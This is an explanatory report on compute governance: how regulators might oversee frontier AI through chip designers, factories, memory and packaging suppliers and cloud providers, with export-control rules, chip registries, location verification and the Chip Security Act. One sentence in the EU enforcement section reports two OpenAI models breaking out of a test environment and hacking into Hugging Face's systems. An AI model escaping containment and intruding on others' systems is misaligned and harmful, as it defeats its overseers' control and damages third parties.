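# Monitoring Chip Makers and Cloud Providers as a Substitute for Overseeing AI Developers

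## Why regulators might watch computing power when AI developers multiply

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that AI systems need. Compute comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work. A small number of companies design, manufacture and rent out these chips. Governments have mostly aimed their rules for advanced AI at frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Some researchers argue that a regulator could learn much of what it needs to know from the companies that supply compute, and that this would matter more as the number of developers grows.

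Direct oversight of a developer is slow, skilled work. Officials have to read the company's safety documents, test its models for dangerous abilities, judge whether its security would stop a thief, and investigate when something goes wrong. Few people can do this well, and AI companies compete to hire them. Little of the work carries over from one company to the next, since each has its own models and procedures, so doubling the number of developers nearly doubles the work.

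A regulator may have few staff to oversee AI developers, as in the European Union. On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, gained the power to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to frontier models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relayed a later New York Times figure of about 40. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. That is roughly one official per company, and sending a request takes less work than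 investigating an incident. In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proper inquiry into one such incident could occupy much of the unit. Government capacity is also a concern in the United States, where Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's own AI expertise.

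### How many developers there are

Counting frontier developers requires a threshold for what counts as frontier, and most researchers base it on training compute. They measure this in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. Two thresholds recur because governments have used them. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a since-rescinded US executive order used 10^26.

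*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) identified only three or four models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22. The 33 came from twelve organisations. Seven are American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are Chinese, Mistral is French, and Aramco is the Saudi state oil company.

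*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples of the most capable models as of March 2025, including models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. None of those three Chinese companies had a model among Epoch AI's 33. Together, the two lists name fifteen developers, and the difference between them suggests that looking for large amounts of compute may miss some capable developers.

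Forecasters expect the number of models above fixed compute thresholds to climb quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecasts similar growth, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Model counts rose quickly at a lower threshold too. Epoch AI found two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and developers released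 more than 40 at that scale in 2023 alone.

Both forecasts date from spring 2025, and developers have not simply kept enlarging their training runs since. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting a lot of compute into experiments that test training methods before they commit to a big run, so the number of models above 10^26 FLOP may lag behind the projections. The forecasts also count models, and one developer can release several. Epoch AI's 33 models averaged just under three per developer. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's 165 models would mean about 60 developers, which is probably too high because established companies add new models every year.

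The choice of threshold matters even more. Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, a threshold that rises as training runs get larger. By that definition, the median forecast is steady at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator who cares only about the current frontier faces a fairly constant caseload. The caseload grows sharply only if the regulator thinks a model above 10^26 FLOP is still dangerous after better ones have overtaken it. That view seems reasonable, since a model that could help someone build a weapon keeps that ability after its successor comes out.

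### The argument in four premises

The case for watching compute rarely appears as a single explicit argument, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: Building frontier AI takes a very large amount of compute.

Premise 2: That compute passes through a small number of firms.

Premise 3: Those firms can see who uses it, and how much.

Premise 4: Watching a few suppliers therefore takes less effort than watching many developers, and the advantage grows as developers multiply.

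Conclusion: A regulator that cannot keep up with every developer should watch the suppliers.

The idea owes most to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argued that governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources between projects and enforce rules. The paper did not propose that governments stop overseeing developers, and it said that compute governance "is not the whole story of AI governance". Treating supplier monitoring as a possible substitute for developer oversight therefore goes further than the paper did. Several of its nineteen authors, including the first, worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raised this interest in their own summary of the work, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and called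 a reader's suspicion healthy.

### From chip to trained model

Companies that own no chip factories, such as Nvidia, design most AI chips. They send their designs to fabs, factories that make chips for other firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, which provide power, cooling and fast connections between the servers. The owner of a data centre may use the chips itself or rent them to customers over the internet, which is known as cloud computing. Most AI development happens on rented chips, so a typical developer never possesses the hardware it depends on.

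Developers use chips to train AI models and to run them. During training, the chips process enormous quantities of text or other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its outputs. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, while one copy of it may need only a few dozen for inference. Inference can still use more compute in total, because millions of people use the model at once. Google estimated that inference took 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021.

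Developers use so much compute for training because researchers have found that performance on the training task improves predictably as they add more, a pattern called scaling laws. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, according to figures in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Spending has also risen. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

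The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. For Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, it is about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak which the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds:

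10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

So 10,000 H100s running for a month reach the EU's threshold. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s for a month or about 32,000 for three months.

The formula is useful to a regulator because companies other than the developer know most of its terms. The supplier knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Only utilisation depends on the developer's engineering, and it cannot exceed 100%. A cloud company could therefore work out, without the customer's help, that 10,000 H100s did at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in those 30 days. Outsiders have much less information. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores, and when it checked this method against models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

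The formula gives the number of operations that a set of chips performed, but it doesn't show whether they went into one large model, forty small experiments or a chatbot's daily traffic.

### What makes compute easy to watch

Sastry and colleagues attributed four properties to compute, and together these do most of the work for the premises about suppliers.

Large computing clusters are detectable. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, so the 10,000 chips in the example above would need about 13 megawatts. Facilities on this scale require permits and power connections, and many are visible from the air. But most large data centres do ordinary computing, and an AI data centre looks the same from above whatever model its customers are training.

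Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two customers cannot use the same processing time, and the owner can always cut off access. Ideas and data are harder to control once published. Anyone can copy a published training method at almost no cost, and no authority can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

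Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team, though talent may matter just as much to what the team produces.

Finally, computing power comes from a concentrated supply chain. Belfield compared AI hardware with the goods that countries control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies.

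Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI on the same properties, and only compute rated high on all four. The trained model rated low on detectability and quantifiability, which is why they want to act early. A training run is much harder to hide than a finished model, which is a set of files that someone can copy, leak or steal and then run on fairly modest hardware. A regulator who waits until people are using the model may never find all the copies.

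The properties give less support to the premise that suppliers can see what regulators need to know. According to Heim and colleagues, a data centre operator can ordinarily observe the number and type of chips a customer uses, when the customer uses them, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. An operator can sometimes tell training from inference this way, because a cluster that serves the public needs constant traffic and a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. But the operator cannot tell from any of this whether the model can help design a pathogen.

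Monitoring computing power mainly helps the regulator sort customers quickly. Suppose that 60 developers rent from six cloud companies. The regulator still has to consider all 60, plus a great many customers that are not AI developers. But it can set aside a customer with 200 chips in minutes, whereas specialists need weeks to evaluate a model. These scarce specialists can then spend their time on the dozen or so customers with enough computing power to matter. This saves time, but less than if the regulator only had to watch six firms instead of 60.

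Monitoring suppliers is most useful when a worrying model still takes thousands of chips but chips are plentiful enough for dozens of organisations to rent that many. Kumar and Manning's forecast describes roughly this situation, since in their model the count above a fixed threshold rises because the supply of compute grows so fast. Monitoring suppliers is less useful if there are few developers. Belfield argued that frontier training costs so much that regulators can concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. If that is right, regulators could probably supervise those companies directly and would have less need to monitor their suppliers. If developers multiply because a dangerous level of ability takes less and less compute, the newcomers may rent too little for any supplier to notice.

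It is unclear how long this approach would remain useful. Belfield assumed that more compute would keep producing better models. He wrote that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws stopped holding, if it became hard to concentrate enough electricity in one place, if algorithms got much better, or if developers found ways to spread a training run across many sites.

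## How few firms control chips, factories and data centres

Compute passes through a small number of firms, but the number varies along the supply chain. A regulator would deal with a single company at some stages and dozens at the last. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers the factories, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers memory, and Epoch AI estimates which companies design AI chips and which own them.

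| Stage | Largest firms | Firms a regulator would face |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML, the only seller | One |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% (revenue, April to June 2026) | One for nearly all AI chips designed outside China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (April to June 2026) | Three |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with most of the capacity | One, possibly two soon |
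| Chip design | Nvidia 61%, Google 20%, Amazon 10%, AMD 5%, Huawei 3% (computing power, July to September 2025) | Five |
| Data centres | Five hyperscalers, 71% together (computing power owned, end of 2025) | Five for most of the compute, dozens for the rest |

### From lithography to chip design

Chip factories, or fabs, use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, a step called lithography. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which fabs rely on for the finest patterns. Nikon and Canon compete with it only in older kinds of machine. A lithography machine lasts for years and can print phone processors as readily as AI chips. A regulator that knew where ASML's machines went could therefore work out which fabs were able to make advanced chips, but would learn almost nothing about who was training models.

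TSMC's 72.5% is a share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for televisions and laptops. Its share of AI chips is higher. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 nanometres, one of the newest generations of manufacturing. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC for their main AI chips. Its share of contract chipmaking has also grown, from 65% in the spring of 2024 to 73% two years later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*.

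TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre products to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, so they have not yet given AI chip designers a second supplier.

A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Only three companies make it in quantity, and their market shares change quickly. SK hynix fell from 64% in mid-2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung rose from 15% to 33%. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, inferred from Korean export statistics, that Samsung had moved ahead by the third quarter of 2026. A regulator would need all three companies, so it matters little which one leads.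 A Chinese company, CXMT, has raised its share of the ordinary memory market from 4% to 10% in a year, but it does not yet appear in Counterpoint Research's figures for HBM.

Packaging joins the processor and the memory on one base. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, so AI chip designers use a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC sends some of this work to other companies but keeps most of it. Wccftech relayed a report that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output for 2026 (*NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*). Wccftech has also reported that Google will use Intel's packaging for its next AI chip, which would give a regulator a second company to watch.

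A regulator could track AI chips more easily through packaging and memory than through fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor silicon. An official counting CoWoS packages would therefore mostly count AI chips, while one counting wafers at TSMC would mostly count chips for phones, laptops and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* puts the four companies' share of packaging lower, at 80 to 85%, after TSMC added capacity during 2025.

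Chip design is a little less concentrated. Nvidia accounts for about three fifths of the computing power sold, and four other companies account for nearly all the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates its Nvidia figures as the most reliable, since Nvidia discloses the most, and its Amazon figures as the least reliable. For the last quarter of 2025, an early Epoch AI estimate was that Amazon added about 390,000 H100-equivalents, while a chart in Voronoi's *Ranked* showed 221,000. An error of that size would change Amazon's share by several percentage points, but it would not increase the number of companies a regulator would have to monitor.

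Google and Amazon have designed chips mainly for their own data centres, so the same company designed and owned the chips behind about 30% of new computing power. That is starting to change. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and supplies them.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the four largest American hyperscalers.

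Ownership of the rest is harder to trace. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world total. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had about 550,000, or 3%. Subtracting CoreWeave, xAI, the hyperscalers and the Chinese companies leaves about 17%, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly twice what OpenAI was using at the time. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns the 17%, but the owners include at least dozens of neoclouds, some building for foreign governments.

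Companies do not publish complete counts of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer sold by dividing the designer's revenue by typical chip prices. It then allocates Nvidia's chips among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated each customer's share of that half.

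Epoch AI checks the result against the buyers' own spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller fraction of Meta's investment than in 2024, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate of the 2025 share to about 13%.

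It also corrects for bulk discounts, because a company that pays less per chip gets more chips for its money. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to what the average price implies, is:

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a 10% discount, this comes to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 6% more chips. Epoch AI then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle result and a 90% range.

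The method seems to work well where a company discloses enough to test it. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity, from which Epoch AI estimated the number of chips it was running. At typical rental prices, those chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. Oracle discloses less and fewer analysts follow it, so the estimates for it are less certain.

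Some limits of these estimates matter for monitoring. An H100-equivalent measures only a chip's theoretical peak speed in 8-bit calculations, so it leaves out differences in memory and software. Epoch AI assigns jointly owned data centres to one company without a strict legal test, and its total for China excludes smuggled chips. The rise from 63% to 71% may not continue, because Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter ending in January 2026.

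### Most running chips may not belong to frontier AI

Ownership is a poor guide to who is developing frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own a great deal, and use much of it for search, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated what five frontier developers were actually using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

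| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. OpenAI's figure is among the better supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. All five developers are American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that leading Chinese developers also belong at the frontier, and they can reach it with much less compute.

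Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, but installing them takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The 6.1 million used by the five developers would be 38% of the total in the first case and 51% in the second, leaving between 5.9 and 9.9 million for everyone else.

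At 100,000 H100s for each month-long training run of 10^26 FLOP, that remainder could in principle support 59 to 99 such runs at once, or 590 to 990 runs of 10^25 FLOP. If all five developers were at the top of their ranges and only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, about 3.2 million would still be left over, enough for 32 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

These numbers are upper limits, because a training run normally needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and the remaining chips are spread across many buildings and mostly, presumably, busy with other work. Some run language models for smaller developers or serve open-weight models to the public. Others generate images and video, or are used for biology and robotics. A small share serves OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the hyperscalers' cloud services, which Epoch AI counts separately from the developers' compute.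 Another large use is recommender systems, the software that picks posts and advertisements. Meta's are now large transformers, the same type of model as a chatbot, so to an outside observer the work may look much like frontier AI.

Tesla shows how hard it could be to identify the relevant AI developers by their compute. The carmaker told investors that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for AI training in September 2025, enough for a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP in a month. A regulator who flagged every organisation with that much compute would have to find out what Tesla was training, and would probably then set it aside because its main AI product is driving software. Tesla likely owns the chips, in which case the regulator could not get this information from a cloud company.

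The largest sites would be the easiest to classify. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and few organisations other than frontier developers can use that much in one place. The difficult cases are probably clusters of about 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are large enough to cross a legal threshold within a few months but which banks, carmakers and advertising companies could also afford. Nobody has published a count of clusters in this range, but if frontier developers concentrate their chips in a few giant sites, most of the smaller clusters must belong to other organisations.

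Google and Meta can each move chips from advertising to frontier training without buying or renting any. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. A regulator who watched only sales and rentals would miss a change in that share.

### OpenAI and Anthropic may take up much of the remainder

The sorting problem would shrink if frontier developers came to use most of the world's compute, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic may be heading that way. Together they used 15 to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of the previous two years, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the pair kept quadrupling and the world kept tripling, their share would grow by a third each year:

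share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The two companies would have 41% of the world's compute after two and a half years and 84% after five, leaving smaller developers to compete for the rest.

Events in 2026 mostly fit the argument. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute during the year, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and was on course for $6 billion in the second, followed by almost $10 billion in the third. By May it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. That deal concentrated compute among frontier developers without adding to their total, because it moved existing capacity from one to another.

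There are good reasons to doubt that the trend will last five years. Epoch AI cautions that so few years of data cannot establish a stable trend, and that long-term contracts already commit much of the world's capacity to other customers. Money is also a constraint, as spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the two companies had taken most of the existing supply, they could grow only as fast as the industry built more. Demand for open-weight models may also be rising, and anyone with suitable chips can serve them.

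If the prediction is right anyway, it strengthens Belfield's case for supervising a few very large developers directly. Anthropic's TPU orders also support that case, because a developer that owns its chips isn't renting them from a cloud provider that could report on it. Broadcom aims to supply Anthropic with one gigawatt of chips in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates would be about 600,000 TPUs. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

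However, everyone else's compute could grow even as their share of it shrinks. If the world's stock triples every year, it grows almost sixteenfold in two and a half years. OpenAI and Anthropic would by then hold 41% of it instead of 20%, but the compute held by everyone else would still have grown about elevenfold. Many more organisations would then have enough compute to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, even if few of them could match the two leaders.

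## What chip designers and chip factories can monitor

A few companies design and make nearly all AI chips, but each knows only part of what happens to a chip. A regulator that relied on them could learn how many AI chips exist and who first bought them, but much less about who uses them.

### From design order to data centre

When Nvidia orders chips that will end up in a Malaysian data centre, it sends TSMC the design and the number of wafers it wants, so TSMC knows who designed the chip, how large it is and how many it is making. If TSMC also packages the chips, it can tell from the high-bandwidth memory that they are probably for AI. TSMC has no ordinary business reason to ask who will use them.

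Nvidia knows who first buys its chips. The buyer is often a server maker, which builds the chips into servers and sells these to a cloud company, directly or through a reseller. Whoever ships the servers knows the delivery address. The cloud company then rents the chips to its own customers.

Nvidia usually can't tell who is using its chips once they are resold or rented out. The owner of a server can sell or move it without telling Nvidia, and a developer who rents chips by the month never appears in a sales record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, has the same difficulty. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trail through many companies and countries that BIS has very few resources to follow. In 2025 TechSpot reported that BIS had no information about where exported chips were.

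Google is an exception, because it keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the chips' location to guard against theft. But Google is also a frontier developer, so a regulator who asked it about its chips would be relying on the developer's own account, with no independent supplier to check it against.

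Nvidia recently began asking neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to list their customers and the capacity each customer needs before it allocates chips to them. Faisal (2026) relayed this from The Information in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements. It can insist on these lists while neoclouds are competing for scarce chips, but would probably find this harder if supply caught up with demand. The lists also go out of date as customers come and go.

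Governments and chip companies have several other ways to fill the gaps. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware-related tools as deployable now, near-term, requiring research, or speculative. Ansari, a computing researcher, based the ratings on a personal reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

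| Tool | What it can establish | Status in December 2026 | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory due diligence | Who designed an advanced chip, and whether export controls cover it | In force in the US | Deployable now (export controls in general) |
| Sales reporting | How many chips went to which buyer | In force for some exports | Deployable now (customs data) |
| Chip registry | The last declared owner of each chip | Only a proposal | Near-term |
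| Location verification | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | In use on some chips | Near-term in software |
| On-chip metering and restriction | How much a chip has computed, or whether it may run | Only a proposal | Requires research |

### Checks at the factory

Under US export rules, a chip factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip in export category 3A090.a, which covers powerful AI chips, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The same presumption applies to packaging companies. Otherwise, a designer could order several modest pieces of silicon from a factory and have another company join them into one powerful chip.

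Designers whom the rules treat as "approved" or "authorised" can comply more easily. For anyone else, the factory or packaging company needs evidence about the chip itself. When BIS introduced the system in January 2025, one way to provide this evidence was to show that the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. This kind of test is hard to cheat because the factory itself prints the transistors.

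In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for designers without approved or authorised status. The ways it narrowed depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Ownership matters because a Chinese company could place an order through a subsidiary elsewhere. The rule also restricts overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

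The checks burden factories, packaging companies and smaller designers, including some whose products have nothing to do with AI, but they let BIS learn about a new designer of powerful chips before the chips reach anyone. A buyer may still hide who ultimately owns the company placing the order. The checks also help little with chips from an established designer such as Nvidia, because it is already clear what those chips are but not where they go.

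### Counting the chips

Sales reporting takes little extra work, since designers and server makers already keep invoices. The November rule requires a limited form of it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS is worried about diversion. Some sales to customers with American headquarters are exempt, but the seller has to report them. The requirements also apply to resales within those countries, so a Malaysian reseller has to comply too, although smugglers will ignore them.

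Customs records offer a partial check on what sellers report. Ansari describes how another researcher, Ramli, used trade data to identify countries that chips pass through on their way to restricted buyers. Such an analysis can show that a country imports far more chips than its data centres could hold, but not which company has the surplus.

A registry would go further by giving each chip an identity and recording every change of owner, from factory to scrapyard. The model is nuclear accountancy, in which inspectors compare the material a country has declared with what they find. For chips, the sum would be:

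chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips in stock or transit − chips at known sites − chips scrapped

Ansari thinks this is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. Nvidia also fuses cryptographic keys into its H100s during manufacture, which could give each chip in a registry an identity that is hard to forge.

The registry would have to be very accurate. A month-long training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 0.5% of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If 1% of the world's chips were unaccounted for, they could in principle support two such runs at once. For a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the tolerable error is ten times smaller.

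The entries are also only declarations until someone checks them, but inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at a site and secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector who picks 300 entries at random and asks to see each chip has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is roughly 0.99^300, or 5%. This works only if the company has no time to borrow replacement chips. Inspections are labour-intensive, and border guards cannot detect a chip from its radiation as they can nuclear material.

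### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with its secret key. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip can be at most 150 kilometres from a server for each millisecond it takes to answer. If it answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. The real distance is shorter, because internet signals take indirect routes and travel more slowly through glass than light does through empty space. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer but cannot make it look closer, unless someone has extracted the key and put it in another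 device. Ansari treats large-scale spoofing as a theoretical concern for now.

The method appears cheap but imprecise. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, with setup and maintenance costing less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait, and it cannot identify a building.

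Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. According to The Decoder, it began as a service that let data centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs (Nvidia's AI chips), initially those of the Blackwell generation. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software is free and combines response times with operating data from the servers. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), a small fraction of those in use.

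Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The company will supplement the software with physical visits, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). The visits are sensible, because the software works best when owners cooperate. Someone who has diverted a chip can keep it offline. Nvidia would then know that the chip had stopped reporting, but not whether it was in China, in a warehouse or broken.

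### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill was milder, avoiding mandatory kill switches and postponing other measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

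The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and on-site audits, and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text asks only for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspector arrives. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is good, and the sampling calculation above depends on it.

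The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, and he does not have the company's statement in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. It also complains that trade associations have created a catch-22 by opposing deployment until someone has validated the technology at global scale.

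Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that location checks are feasible when chip owners cooperate. Nobody has shown that the system works at scale against owners who try to defeat the checks, so the objection that checks are infeasible is stronger in that case.

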